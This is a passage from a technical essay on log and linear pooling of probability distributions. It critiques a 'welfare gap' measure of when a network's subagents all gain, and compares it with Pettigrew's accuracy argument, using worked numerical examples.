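The changes in probability sum to zero, so we can read the gap as a set of transfers. The log pool moves 0.0588 of Ann's probability away from soup, 0.0375 of it to pasta and the rest to curry. Each unit moved from soup to pasta adds log(0.90/0.09), or 2.30, to her gap, and each unit moved from soup to curry subtracts log 9, or 2.20. The transfer to pasta therefore adds 0.086, and the transfer to curry subtracts 0.047. A member with a uniform distribution always has a gap of zero, because it values every outcome equally.

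The third form uses an identity from the first section: if outcomes follow P, the expected log score of P_i is −H(P) − KL(P || P_i). Under P_i itself it is −H(P_i). Subtracting gives

Δ_i = H(P_i) − H(P) − KL(P || P_i)

For Ann, this is 0.358 − 0.277 − 0.041 = 0.040. Since KL divergence is never negative, a member can gain only if the pool has lower entropy than the member's own distribution. Strict unanimous benefit therefore requires the pool to have lower entropy than every member's distribution.

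Lee and colleagues also express the gap as a covariance. Let Q_i(x) = P(x)/P_i(x), the factor by which pooling multiplies member i's probability for x. The average of Q_i under P_i is 1, and E_P[log P_i] equals E_{P_i}[Q_i log P_i], so

Δ_i = E_{P_i}[Q_i log P_i] − E_{P_i}[Q_i] E_{P_i}[log P_i] = Cov_{P_i}(log P_i, Q_i)

A member therefore gains if pooling tends to raise the probability of outcomes it likes, where the tendency is weighted by the member's own probabilities. Pooling multiplies Ann's probabilities by 0.35 for soup, 1.04 for pasta and 3.13 for curry. She gains even though pooling roughly triples the probability of curry, her least favourite dish, because she gave it a probability of only 1%.

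The covariance condition holds for any utility function W_i in place of log P_i, and Lee and colleagues choose the logarithm only after defining the gap in general. In their first example of unanimous benefit, each member is nearly certain of one outcome and wants another. Suppose there are three such members, and each gives probability 0.98 to the outcome it expects and 0.01 to the one it wants. Each has utility 0 if it gets the outcome it wants and −1 otherwise, so its expected utility alone is −0.99. Their log pool is uniform, which raises this to −0.67. The members are better off only if the distributions decide what happens, because if the distributions are beliefs, pooling has only made the members more hopeful.

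### The argument from training

Lee and colleagues say that the training objective, the log-probability of the data, dictates their choice of log P_i. Training explains why a logarithm appears, but the logarithm is used differently in the welfare gap.

Training changes the distribution inside the logarithm while the outcomes come from the data, whereas the welfare gap keeps that distribution fixed at P_i and changes the source of the outcomes. The same shift between distributions can therefore lower a network's expected score in training but count as a gain for a member. If the data follow (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), a network gets its best expected log score by holding exactly that distribution, and moving to the more confident (0.783, 0.196, 0.022) would lower its expected score by 0.12. But by the measure of Lee and colleagues, a member with the distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) would gain 0.21 if outcomes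 followed the more confident one.

Training also scores the output of the whole network, which is the pool P. This supports the claim that the network is optimised for a high log P on the data, but it is a further assumption that each subagent wants a high log P_i.

### Gains from sharpening

The member can gain this 0.21 even by pooling with an identical member. Squaring and rescaling (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) gives the more confident distribution, as in the earlier pool of two identical members with weights of 1. The expected log P_i rises from −0.898 to −0.685. In the third form, this gain is the 0.304 fall in entropy minus the KL divergence of 0.091.

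Every member that is not uniform can gain this way. Let P_s be P_i raised to the power s and rescaled. The derivative of E_{P_s}[log P_i] with respect to s is the variance of log P_i under P_s, which is positive unless all outcomes have the same probability. A higher s therefore always means a higher expected utility:

| Power s | Distribution | Welfare gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.47, 0.33, 0.19) | −0.19 |
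| 1 | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0 |
| 2 | (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) | 0.21 |
| 3 | (0.89, 0.11, 0.004) | 0.30 |
| no limit | (1, 0, 0) | 0.39 |

The best possible P puts all its probability on the member's most likely outcome, because no average of log P_i can exceed its highest value. A language model's temperature setting does the same thing to its output, with s equal to one divided by the temperature. By this measure, a model acting alone would always be better off at a temperature of zero, where it writes the most likely token every time.

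Ann's gain is also small compared with what she could get by sharpening. The pool with Ben is worth 0.040 to her, while pasta every day would be worth 0.252. Lee and colleagues prove that strict unanimous benefit is possible by using a group that works like Ann and Ben. Its members are all nearly certain of the same outcome, and the pool gives that outcome an even higher probability.

### If members value variety

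If Ann would be better off with pasta every day, it is puzzling that her own distribution gives soup 9%. The usual explanation of softmax behaviour is that the agent maximises expected utility plus entropy. For a utility of log P_i, the value of any distribution Q is then

E_Q[log P_i] + H(Q) = −KL(Q || P_i)

This reaches its maximum of zero at Q = P_i, so a member should now choose its own distribution. Pooling changes its welfare by −KL(P || P_i), which is negative for any pool P that differs from P_i. Ann loses 0.041 from pooling with Ben, because her gain under the original measure came entirely from a fall in entropy, which this version subtracts.

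An intermediate version gives entropy a weight of τ. Pooling then changes Ann's welfare by 0.040 − 0.080τ, so she gains if τ is below about 0.49. But at τ = 0.49, the best distribution for someone with her utilities is proportional to P_i raised to the power 1/τ, or roughly its square. That distribution would give pasta about 99%, rather than the 90% Ann gives it.

The same difficulty arises with measures other than entropy. If P_i is the best distribution by the member's own standard, no pool can improve on it. For a member to gain, some other distribution must score higher than P_i by that standard.

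### Randomness as error

P_i is less than ideal for an agent if we interpret its spread as the result of mistakes in choosing. Suppose Ann's utilities are log P_i and she would like pasta every day, but she chooses imprecisely and sometimes orders the wrong dish. Economists often use softmax to describe choices with random errors of this kind. Ann then benefits from a pool that gives less probability to the wrong dishes.

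The log pool does this for Ann and Ben because Ann's most common mistake is soup and Ben's is curry, so each corrects the other. Ann's utility for pasta exceeds her utility for soup by 2.3 and for curry by 4.5, and Ben's figures are the other way round. Averaging their utilities puts pasta ahead of both by 3.4, which lowers the chance of not getting pasta from 10% to 6.25%. Ann would gain more from pasta every day, but on this reading that is no objection, since she can't choose that precisely on her own.

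This makes the welfare gap a reasonable measure under fairly strict conditions. The pool has to determine what happens, and the spread in P_i has to come from error rather than uncertainty or a taste for variety. The group must also make errors on the same scale as its members, since it applies the same softmax to its average utility.

The second condition is doubtful for a language model. After the words "my favourite colour is", a good model spreads its probability over several colours because different people write different things. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* cites evidence that networks trained on the log score tend to be calibrated, meaning that outcomes to which they assign a 10% probability occur about 10% of the time. A calibrated network's spread accurately describes the data, so sharpening it would introduce errors. A subagent also never controls the output alone,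 so the lottery it would face outside the group is hypothetical.

One can also use the gap without treating the members as agents. In *When Do Transformer Components Compose?*, Ren, Lee and Kondor measure it for components of trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They ask whether the gap has empirical content even if the components aren't interpreted as subagents. A positive gap then describes how a component's output relates to the whole network's, without implying that the component is better off.

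### When members judge by their own beliefs

If P_i is a belief, member i should judge the pool P as a forecast. The member believes that outcomes follow P_i, so, as the first section showed, it expects any pool that differs from P_i to score worse than P_i does, by KL(P_i || P). The welfare gap instead scores the member's distribution on outcomes drawn from the pool.

The standards disagree about Ann and Ben:

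| Standard | Change for members 1 and 2 | Change for Ann and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare gap | −0.707 | 0.040 |
| Expected utility plus entropy, −KL(P \|\| P_i) | −0.446 | −0.041 |
| Own expectation of the log score, −KL(P_i \|\| P) | −0.386 | −0.047 |

The last row is negative for any strictly proper score, meaning one for which the expected score, calculated using any distribution, is best for that distribution alone. Pettigrew (2016), in *On the accuracy of group credences*, reports an argument by James Joyce for requiring scores to be strictly proper. Suppose your evidence makes 0.7 the only rational credence (degree of belief) in some claim, but with that credence you expect 0.6 to be at least as accurate. If accuracy were all that mattered, you could switch to 0.6 without new evidence, which would be irrational.

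A member may change its mind after hearing the others. Ann might conclude that Ben knows something about the curry and revise her forecast before they pool. Her revised distribution then replaces P_i, and she expects the revised one to do best.

### Pettigrew's argument for linear pooling

Members who each expect to do best alone can still agree that one group forecast is better than another. Pettigrew argues from such agreement to linear pooling, using three premises:

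1. The value of a group's credences is their accuracy. A single measure of inaccuracy applies to them, and all members accept it. It is continuous and strictly proper, and it adds up the inaccuracy of the credence in each proposition.
2. If every member expects one set of credences to be more accurate than another, the second cannot be the group's.
3. For any set of credences that is not a linear pool of the members', there is a linear pool that every member expects to be more accurate. For a linear pool, there is no alternative that every member expects to be at least as accurate.

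The third premise is a theorem, which is easiest to see with the quadratic score. Under this score, the inaccuracy of a credence is its squared distance from 1 if the proposition is true and from 0 if it is false. A set of credences can be represented as a point with one coordinate for each proposition. A member expects any other point to be more inaccurate than its own by the squared distance between them. If the group's point lies outside the convex hull of the members' points, moving it to the nearest point of the hull brings it closer to all of them. If the group's point is already in the hull, it is a weighted average of the members' points. It is then the unique point with the smallest average squared distance to them, with the same weights, so any other point is further from at least one member.

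In an earlier example, two members held (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). Each expects a quadratic inaccuracy, summed over all events, of 1.16 from its own distribution, 1.25 from the equally weighted linear pool and 1.26 from the log pool. The second premise therefore rules out the log pool for this pair, although it is only slightly worse than the linear pool.

The conclusion is weaker than the name "linear pooling" suggests, because the three premises don't require the same weights for every set of opinions. They require only that the group's credences be some weighted average of the members', which is the hull condition from the discussion of shared expected values. In Pettigrew's example, three climate scientists have credences of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 in a rise in sea level. All three would expect a group credence of 0.2 to be more accurate than 0.1, which rules out 0.1, but any group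 credence from 0.2 to 0.5 is allowed. With only two outcomes, the log pool always satisfies the hull condition.

The second premise is the most open to dispute. Pettigrew himself rejects the general principle that a group should share every opinion its members share. The three scientists all deny that the credence should be 0.21, yet 0.21 is acceptable for the group. He defends the narrower premise by analogy with action. If scientists with the same utilities all prefer one policy, he argues, it would be bizarre to say that the group prefers another. But members can also agree because each lacks evidence that the other has. The two detectives' combined evidence proved Alice guilty, but each detective would expect a linear pool that gives her guilt a probability of 0.5 to be more accurate than certainty that she is guilty.

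Pettigrew deals with such cases by distinguishing a group credence that summarises the members' opinions from one that summarises the knowledge spread among them. In his example, two historians each find one of a pair of documents that together would prove a theory, and each doubts that the other document exists. The theory gets a low credence in a summary of their opinions but a high one in a summary of their knowledge. His argument is about the first kind of summary. Kinney (2022), in *Why Average When You Can Stack?*, replies that if only accuracy matters, a group should, where possible, combine the statistical models behind its members' credences instead of averaging the credences.

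An older argument by Sarah Moss also leads to the linear pool, by picking the credences that minimise the average of the members' expected inaccuracies. With the log score, this is equivalent to minimising Σ_i b_i KL(P_i || P), as in the earlier derivation. Pettigrew objects that Moss's argument assumes averaging is the right way to combine judgements, which is the point in dispute. His own argument relies only on the members' unanimous comparisons.

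Lee and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the linear pool, proving that under their measure it can never give strict unanimous benefit. This doesn't contradict Pettigrew's result, because the two measures define gain differently. Pettigrew's members each predict the outcomes from their own distribution and ask which forecast would be most accurate, while the members of Lee and colleagues ask how much they would like the outcomes that the pool brings about.

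### A guarantee for the group as a whole

The log pool does have a guaranteed advantage on the log score, which doesn't depend on anyone's expectations. This is where the forecaster's guaranteed profit in the earlier payment example came from. Taking the logarithm of its formula gives, for every outcome x,

log P(x) − Σ_i b_i log P_i(x) = −log Z

The left side is the pool's surplus, its log score minus the weighted average of the members' log scores. The right side is the same for every outcome, and it is positive unless all members with positive weight hold the same distribution, in which case Z is 1 and the surplus is zero. No other forecast guarantees as large a surplus. It would have to give every outcome at least as much probability as the log pool does, which is impossible for a different distribution because both sum to one.

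*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* also interprets the surplus as an improvement over picking a member at random according to the weights and using that member's forecast. For the original canteen members, the surplus is the forecaster's profit of 0.446:

| Dish served | Member 1's score | Member 2's score | Average | Log pool's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | −0.446 | −3.219 | −1.833 | −1.386 |
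| Pasta | −1.139 | −1.139 | −1.139 | −0.693 |
| Curry | −3.219 | −0.446 | −1.833 | −1.386 |

The linear pool also never scores below the average, but its surplus is 0.754 for soup or curry and zero for pasta.

A pool can beat the average of its members' scores and still do much worse than one of them. If the canteen serves soup, member 1 would have scored 0.94 more with its own forecast than with the pool. The difference can be much larger. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, one expert gives an outcome a probability of e^(−T), another gives it 1/2, and the outcome occurs. With T = 20 and equal weights, the experts score −20 and −0.69, and the log pool scores about −10. This is 0.35 above the experts' average but more than 9 below the better expert's score.

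The guarantee also concerns the score of P, while the welfare gap always uses log P_i. The surplus in fact counts against the members' welfare. Since −log Z is equal to Σ_i b_i KL(P || P_i), the weighted average of the welfare gaps is

Σ_i b_i Δ_i = Σ_i b_i H(P_i) − H(P) − (−log Z)

For members 1 and 2, this is 0.779 − 1.040 − 0.446 = −0.707. Their disagreement gives the group a surplus of 0.446 as a forecaster and lowers the members' average welfare by the same amount.

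The guarantee does give every member a gain if the members forecast about equally well. Suppose outcomes follow an actual distribution D, such as the frequencies in a network's training data. Adopting the pool's forecast raises member i's expected log score unless that score already exceeds the group's weighted average by −log Z or more. If the canteen serves soup and curry equally often, members 1 and 2 have the same expected score and both improve by 0.446. If it serves soup 80% of the time, member 2 improves by 1.28 and member 1 does worse by 0.39. Expected log score under D is closer than the welfare gap to what training rewards, because the outcomes come from the data and the distribution being scored is the one that changes.

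## Which groups can gain together: two outcomes, three outcomes, and linear pools

Ann and Ben both gain from their log pool, as measured by the welfare gap, while the two canteen members both lose. According to Lee and colleagues, members whose distributions differ cannot all gain when there are only two possible outcomes, and they can never all gain from a linear pool. With three or more outcomes, everyone in some groups can gain from a log pool. These results are theorems about the gap, so they hold whether or not the gap is a good measure of benefit.

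### Two outcomes

Suppose the canteen serves only soup or pasta. Let x_i be member i's probability for soup and x the pool's. Pooling changes the probability of soup by x − x_i and that of pasta by the same amount in the other direction, so the welfare gap is

Δ_i = (x − x_i) log x_i − (x − x_i) log(1 − x_i) = (x − x_i) log [x_i / (1 − x_i)]

The last logarithm is positive if member i favours soup and negative if it favours pasta. A member therefore gains only if the pool gives the member's favoured dish a higher probability than the member does.

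The log pool's odds are a weighted geometric average of the members' odds, so if two members differ and both have positive weight, x lies strictly between x_1 and x_2. Let x_1 be the smaller. If both members favour soup, member 2 loses, because the pool gives soup a lower probability than member 2 does. If both favour pasta, member 1 loses for the same reason. If they favour different dishes, the pool gives each member's preferred dish a lower probability than that member does, so both lose. The formula also covers the case of a member at exactly 1/2, which Lee and colleagues leave out. That member's gap is zero, and the other member loses.

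Their proof covers two members, but the argument extends to any number. The pool lies strictly between the lowest and the highest of the members' probabilities. If the highest is above 1/2, the member who holds it loses. Otherwise the lowest is below 1/2, and the member who holds it loses.

For members at 0.6 and 0.7 with equal weights, the pool is about 0.652. The first member gains 0.021 and the second loses 0.041.

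Lee and colleagues attribute the result to a zero-sum tension, in which raising one member's log-likelihood must lower the other's. That tension exists only between members who favour different dishes. The members at 0.6 and 0.7 would both like the canteen to serve soup more often. They can't both gain because the second member gains only if the pool is above 0.7, and no average of 0.6 and 0.7 is that high.

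### Weights that sum to more than one

If each of these members has a weight of 1, the pool multiplies their odds instead of averaging them. The odds of soup become 3/2 × 7/3 = 7/2, a probability of about 0.778. This is higher than either member's probability, and both gain, the first by 0.072 and the second by 0.066. Lee and colleagues assume weights that sum to one, so the example doesn't contradict their theorem, but it shows that the theorem depends on that assumption. With equal weights, both members gain once the weights sum to more than about 1.35. If the members favour different dishes, no weights let both gain, because one needs x to be above 1/2 and the other needs it to be below 1/2.

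In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) present the same product as a rule for someone who learns a peer's credence. They defend it as a simple substitute for full Bayesian updating when the peers' evidence probably differs. They call a result higher than either person's credence "synergy", and count it as a merit of the rule. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) describes a supporting result of Dietrich's, which shows that for opinions about objective chances, the rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

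The fact that a language model's subagents all respond to the same text doesn't settle what their weights should sum to. The shared text seemed to favour weights that sum to one, but Easwaran and colleagues doubt that "the same evidence" is a clear idea. They imagine two people who sex chicks by eye and cannot say how they do it. Both look at the same chick, and one is 70% sure that it is male while the other is 90% sure. They may be responding to different visual cues. If so, multiplying their odds, which gives about 95%, may be reasonable. Two components of a network could likewise respond to different features of one text.

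### Three outcomes

With a third outcome, members can gain even if the weights sum to one. Consider two members with equal weights:

| | Default | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.899 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Member 2 | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Log pool | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Linear pool | 0.899 | 0.0505 | 0.0505 |

The geometric averages are 0.899, 0.01 and 0.01, which sum to 0.919, and dividing each by that sum gives the log pool. Each member's expected utility rises by 0.129 under the log pool, from −0.333 to −0.204, and falls by 0.228 under the linear pool.

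The pools differ in where they move probability. The log pool takes 0.0891 from outcome 1, member 1's private outcome. It moves 0.0792 of this to the default, which member 1 prefers to outcome 1 by log(0.899/0.1), or 2.20, so this transfer adds 0.174 to the gap. It moves the other 0.0099 to outcome 2, which member 1 likes less than outcome 1 by log 100, or 4.61, so this transfer subtracts 0.046. The linear pool moves 0.0495 from outcome 1 to outcome 2 and nothing to the default, so it makes only the transfer that harms member 1.

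Ann and Ben have the same structure, with pasta as the default. How probable the default must be for both to gain depends on how much they disagree about the other outcomes. Here each thinks their own private outcome is 100 times as likely as the other's, so both gain when the default has a probability above about 0.68.

### Larger groups and unequal weights

The example is the smallest case, with ε = 0.1, of a general construction by Lee and colleagues. For n members, the construction has n + 1 outcomes, consisting of one shared default and one private outcome for each member. Member i assigns a small probability ε to its own private outcome, the much smaller ε^(n+1) to each of the others' private outcomes, and the rest to the default.

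With equal weights, the geometric average for any private outcome is

ε^(1/n) × ε^((n+1)(n−1)/n) = ε^n

so the log pool gives the default nearly all the probability. Member i's private outcome falls from ε to about ε^n, and nearly all of the difference goes to the default. Each unit of that transfer adds about log(1/ε), so the gain is close to ε log(1/ε). Meanwhile, the other n − 1 private outcomes rise to about ε^n each. Member i likes each of them less than its own by log(ε/ε^(n+1)), or n log(1/ε), so the loss is close to n(n − 1) ε^n log(1/ε). As ε shrinks, the loss shrinks faster than the gain, so every member gains if ε is small enough. For three members with ε = 0.1, the pool puts 99.7% on the default, and each member gains 0.199.

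The construction also works with unequal weights, provided no member has all the weight. If member i has weight b_i, the weighted geometric average for its private outcome is ε raised to the power n + 1 − n b_i. This power is above 1 whenever b_i is below 1, so the private outcome still becomes much rarer than ε if ε is small. How small ε must be for the construction to work depends heavily on the weights. By my calculation from the paper's formula, two members with equal weights need ε below about 0.23, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 require it to be below about 0.004. ε must be smaller when one member has most of the weight because that member's private outcome keeps much of its probability, and the other member strongly dislikes that outcome.

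Lee and colleagues state the theorem for any number of members and any set of at least three outcomes. Their construction for n members needs n + 1 outcomes, so it doesn't directly cover ten members with three outcomes, but copying members extends it to such cases. Suppose five members hold (0.899, 0.1, 0.001), the other five hold (0.899, 0.001, 0.1), and each has a weight of 0.1. The weights in each half add up to 1/2, so the log pool is the same as for two members with equal weights. Each copy has the same distribution and the same pool as the original, so all ten members gain 0.129.

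The weights can be unequal, because each camp behaves like one member with the camp's total weight. The ten members can also all be made different by changing their distributions slightly. The gap varies continuously with the distributions, so the gains stay positive if the changes are small enough. For a similar reason, extra outcomes can be added as long as every member gives them negligible probability. A language model's vocabulary therefore has more than enough outcomes for such groups.

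### Why a linear pool always harms someone

For any pool P, the weighted average of the members' gaps is

Σ_i b_i Δ_i = [Σ_i b_i H(P_i) − H(P)] − Σ_i b_i KL(P || P_i)

Entropy is strictly concave, so a mixture of different distributions has higher entropy than those distributions have on average. The excess is Σ_i b_i KL(P_i || P), which is positive unless all the members with positive weight agree. The expression in brackets is therefore negative for a linear pool of differing members. The formula then subtracts KL divergences, which are never negative, so the average gap is negative and at least one member loses. In the three-outcome example, the average gap is 0.333 − 0.397 − 0.164 = −0.228.

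Lee and colleagues explain this by treating the linear pool as a lottery over members, in which drawing a member whose preferences strongly oppose the others' can greatly harm the others. But the theorem also applies to members with similar tastes. Suppose two members hold (0.6, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1), so both favour the first outcome. The equally weighted linear pool gives that outcome a probability of 0.75. The first member gains 0.061, but the second loses 0.330.

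A better explanation compares each member's gap when the group adopts the other's distribution. If the group adopted P_2, member 1's gap would be H(P_1) − H(P_2) − KL(P_2 || P_1). If it adopted P_1, member 2's gap would be H(P_2) − H(P_1) − KL(P_1 || P_2). The entropies cancel when we add the two gaps, leaving −KL(P_2 || P_1) − KL(P_1 || P_2). So any gain to member 1 when the lottery draws member 2 is smaller than member 2's loss when the lottery draws member 1.

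### Every pool in the convex hull

The proof doesn't require the weights to stay the same from one group to the next. It therefore extends from linear pools to any pool in the convex hull of the members, a step that Lee and colleagues don't take. If P = Σ_i w_i P_i for some non-negative weights w_i that sum to one, we can average the gaps with those weights:

Σ_i w_i Δ_i = [Σ_i w_i H(P_i) − H(P)] − Σ_i w_i KL(P || P_i) ≤ 0

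If the members with positive w_i hold different distributions, the average is below zero and at least one of them loses. If they all hold the same distribution, P is that distribution and their gaps are zero. Either way, at least one member does not gain.

The two-outcome theorem is a special case, because with two outcomes the hull is the interval between the lowest and highest probabilities, and the log pool always lies in it. With unit weights, however, members at 0.6 and 0.7 have a pool of 0.778, which is outside the interval. The number of outcomes and the type of averaging matter because they determine whether the pool can leave the hull. Leaving it is necessary for everyone to gain, but not sufficient. For example, the log pool of the original canteen members is outside their hull, and both members lose.

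A pool preserves every expectation that its members share if and only if it lies in the convex hull of their distributions. Strict unanimous benefit is therefore incompatible with unanimity about expectations whenever a group's members differ. If a pool strictly benefits everyone, there is some bet that every member values at a certain price or more, but that the group values at less than that price.

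In the three-outcome example, that bet is a ticket that pays £1 if the default doesn't occur. Both members value it at 10.1p, but it is worth about 2.2p under the log pool.

This example also breaches event-wise unanimity, since the members agree on 0.899 for the default and the pool gives it 0.978. The members' gain depends entirely on that breach. Suppose the group had to keep the default at 0.899 but could divide the remaining 0.101 however it liked, with q for outcome 1 and 0.101 − q for outcome 2. The gaps would be

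Δ_1 = (q − 0.1) log 100 and Δ_2 = (0.001 − q) log 100

Member 1 gains only if q is above 0.1, and member 2 gains only if q is below 0.001, so no distribution consistent with their agreement about the default can benefit both.

If every member of a group gains in the sense of Lee and colleagues, the group's forecast is outside the hull. By Pettigrew's theorem, the members would then all vote to replace that forecast with some linear pool. In the example, each member expects the log pool to score 0.143 worse than its own distribution on the log score, and the linear pool to score only 0.064 worse.

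If the numbers are purely preferences, the pool just sets how often the default happens, and both members are glad that it happens more often than either would have arranged alone. If the numbers are purely beliefs, the group has no good reason, by its members' standards, to be more confident than they are, unless they had separate evidence. Lee and colleagues give the numbers both roles, and no pooling rule can meet the demands of both when the members differ.

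### Members who can never gain together

In some groups, no choice of weights lets every member gain. Lee and colleagues show this with n members and n outcomes. Member i gives outcome i a probability of 1 − ε and divides the remaining ε equally among the other outcomes. As ε approaches zero, the weighted sum of the gaps falls without limit, so at least one member must lose.

In their proof, however, how small ε must be depends on the weights. The theorem promises more than this: a single group that fails for every choice of weights. A direct calculation with the welfare gap, which is not in the paper, supplies what is missing. Suppose member i gives outcome i a probability of a and every other outcome a smaller probability c. The log-probability of all the other outcomes is the same, so

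Δ_i = [P(i) − a] log a + [a − P(i)] log c = [P(i) − a] log(a/c)

Member i gains only if the pool gives its favourite a probability above a. If a is at least 1/2, two members can't both gain, because their two favourites would need a total probability above 1. This holds for every distribution the group could adopt, because the argument doesn't depend on the weights or on log pooling.

Weaker preferences also prevent the members from all gaining at once. Since a is larger than c, it is also larger than 1/n, so n favourites with probabilities of at least a would again sum to more than 1, and at least one member always loses. Three canteen members who each give a different dish 0.4 and the other two 0.3 hardly disagree, yet no menu could benefit all of them. More generally, the number of members who can gain at once is less than 1/a. With ten outcomes and a = 0.3, at most three of the ten members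 can gain.

These members lack a compromise, because each is indifferent among the outcomes other than its favourite. But even members with a compromise can't always gain together. The original canteen members both find pasta tolerable, but serving it every day would leave each 0.36 worse off than its own distribution does. No other menu has a higher average utility for the two, so none can benefit both.

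Certainty of a given outcome benefits member i if log P_i(x) is above −H(P_i), or equivalently if P_i(x) is above e^(−H(P_i)). For the canteen members, this threshold is 0.46, and they give pasta only 0.32. For the members in the three-outcome example it is 0.72, and they give the default 0.899. If some outcome passes this test for every member, at least one distribution benefits them all. The log pool may still fail to do so. In each pair below, the two members have the same gap:

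| Members | Shared option for certain | Log pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.64, 0.32, 0.04) and (0.04, 0.32, 0.64) | −0.36 | −0.71 | −0.83 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | 0.39 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Ann and Ben | 0.25 | 0.04 | −0.09 |
| (0.899, 0.1, 0.001) and (0.899, 0.001, 0.1) | 0.23 | 0.13 | −0.23 |

The second pair would gain the most if their shared outcome were certain, but they lose under the log pool. It raises the probability of that outcome only from 0.60 to 0.63, because it shifts probability there only to the extent that the members disagree about the other two outcomes. Unit weights would raise it to 0.86, and each member would gain 0.21. With weights that sum to one, the pair could gain if they disagreed more. If they held (0.6, 0.399999, 0.000001) and (0.6, 0.000001, 0.399999), each would nearly veto the other's private outcome. The log pool would then give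 the shared outcome a probability of 0.998, and each member would gain about 0.15.

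## Splitting an agent into subagents

So far, we have started with the members and derived the pool from them. With a trained network, we start with the pool P, given by the network's output, and must find the members to treat the network as a group.

### Solving for the last member

Suppose P gives every outcome a positive probability. Pick weights that sum to one, with b_1 above zero, and pick members 2 to n however you like, provided they also give every outcome a positive probability. The log pool's formula then determines member 1:

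P_1(x) ∝ P(x)^(1/b_1) Π_(i≥2) P_i(x)^(−b_i/b_1)

Raising P_1(x) to the power b_1 gives P(x) times Π_(i≥2) P_i(x)^(−b_i), apart from a constant. In the pool, the other members' factors cancel that product and leave P(x). The formula for P_1(x) is positive for every outcome, so it can always be rescaled into a distribution. Lee and colleagues use this construction to prove that every strictly positive distribution can be written as the log pool of any number of members, with any weights, provided at least two are positive. The members can all differ from one another and from P.

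Suppose a group with distribution P = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has two equally weighted members, and member 2 holds (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), which favours the outcome that is least likely under P. Squaring P gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing by member 2's probabilities gives 1.8, 0.3 and 0.02, and rescaling gives member 1 the distribution (0.849, 0.142, 0.009). The log pool of the two members' distributions is then P. A solution would exist even if member 2 had a weight of 0.9, but member 1 would have to be more than 99.99% certain of the first outcome.

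The linear pool doesn't allow this much freedom. With equal weights, member 1 would have to assign the probabilities 2P − P_2 = (1.0, 0.3, −0.3), but a probability can't be negative. Member 2's weight can be at most 0.2, because with a higher weight its contribution alone would push the pool's probability for the third outcome above 0.1.

P can be split into subagents in very many ways. A distribution over k outcomes has k − 1 free parameters, so n subagents with fixed weights have n(k − 1). Requiring them to pool to P removes k − 1 of these, leaving (n − 1)(k − 1). For ten subagents and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, about 900,000 parameters remain free.

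Lee and colleagues regard this flexibility as a merit, since a person may also have an unbounded set of overlapping desires. They prove that one can choose several subagents in advance and then complete the group. They add at least two more members so that all the members can be distinct, though one would be enough to satisfy the equation. The only restriction is that a member with positive weight cannot assign zero probability to an outcome that P allows. Every strictly positive character therefore appears in some decomposition of every strictly positive P, so finding a particular one in some decomposition of a network is no evidence about the network.

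One could narrow the choice by accepting only decompositions in which every member gains. This rule would exclude the split above, in which member 1 has a welfare gap of −0.69 and member 2 has a gap of −0.37.

### Splitting one member of a group

A person who belongs to a team may also be a coalition of drives. Suppose member 1 has weight b_1, and we replace it with subagents P_(1,1) to P_(1,m) whose weights b_(1,j) sum to b_1. The split is compatible if the subagents, pooled among themselves with weights b_(1,j)/b_1, give P_1. Up to a constant, their joint contribution to the larger group is then

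Π_j P_(1,j)(x)^(b_(1,j)) = [Π_j P_(1,j)(x)^(b_(1,j)/b_1)]^(b_1) ∝ P_1(x)^(b_1)

This is exactly what member 1 contributed, so the group's pool doesn't change. The linear pool has the same property, because an average of averages is an average.

The members' gains do change. Ann, who gives soup, pasta and curry the probabilities (0.09, 0.90, 0.01), gains 0.040 from pooling with Ben. Split her into two halves with a weight of 1/4 each. One half divides her probability for soup by some factor, the other multiplies it by the same factor, and both then rescale. The halves always pool to Ann, so the canteen's menu stays the same and Ben still gains 0.040. The halves fare as follows:

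| Factor | Gap of the half that avoids soup | Gap of the half that favours soup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 10 | −0.19 | −0.12 |
| 100 | −0.30 | −2.16 |
| 1,000 | −0.38 | −4.56 |

The half that favours soup loses so much because the group serves pasta 94% of the time, and each further factor of ten makes pasta about ten times less probable in that half's distribution. Lee and colleagues use the same kind of split to prove that, in general, any member who gains has a compatible split in which one part loses as much as you like. This is possible because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit.

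Conversely, if we count the pool of Ann and Ben as a single agent acting alone, its gap is zero, yet both of its parts gain. So whether everyone in a group benefits depends on how finely we divide the group. Lee and colleagues want a theory that applies at every scale, and they acknowledge that this would require everyone to still benefit after such splits. They leave the conditions under which this holds to future work.

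### Copies and small changes

Replacing a member with identical copies, which Lee and colleagues call cloning, changes neither the pool nor anyone's gap, as the earlier group of ten members showed. Social choice theory has a different condition for duplicated options, called independence of clones, under which adding a copy of a candidate should not change an election's winner. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) adapts this condition to the training of language models on human preferences. The log pool can fail a condition of this kind. If the original canteen added a second pasta with the same utilities as the first, softmax would raise the total probability of pasta from 1/2 to 2/3.

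The gap varies continuously, so if a member gains, parts that differ little enough from that member also gain. Both of Ann's halves gain as long as the factor is below about 1.37.

Lee and colleagues also prove a result they call openness: if P has a decomposition in which every member gains, so does every distribution close enough to P. Multiplying each member's probability for x by P'(x)/P(x) and rescaling turns the pool from P into a nearby distribution P', because the weights sum to one. The members change only slightly, so by continuity their gains stay positive. For example, Ann and Ben's pool is (0.031, 0.938, 0.031). Moving it to (0.04, 0.93, 0.03) this way gives Ann a gain of 0.057 and Ben a gain of 0.018.

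The theorem doesn't specify how far P can move or show that any given network has such a decomposition. A decomposition in which every member gains is also never unique, because one can keep P fixed, change one member slightly and solve for another, and by continuity every member will still gain.

Some distributions have no such decomposition. If the pool is the uniform distribution U, the gap of a member R is

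H(R) − H(U) − KL(U || R) = −KL(R || U) − KL(U || R)

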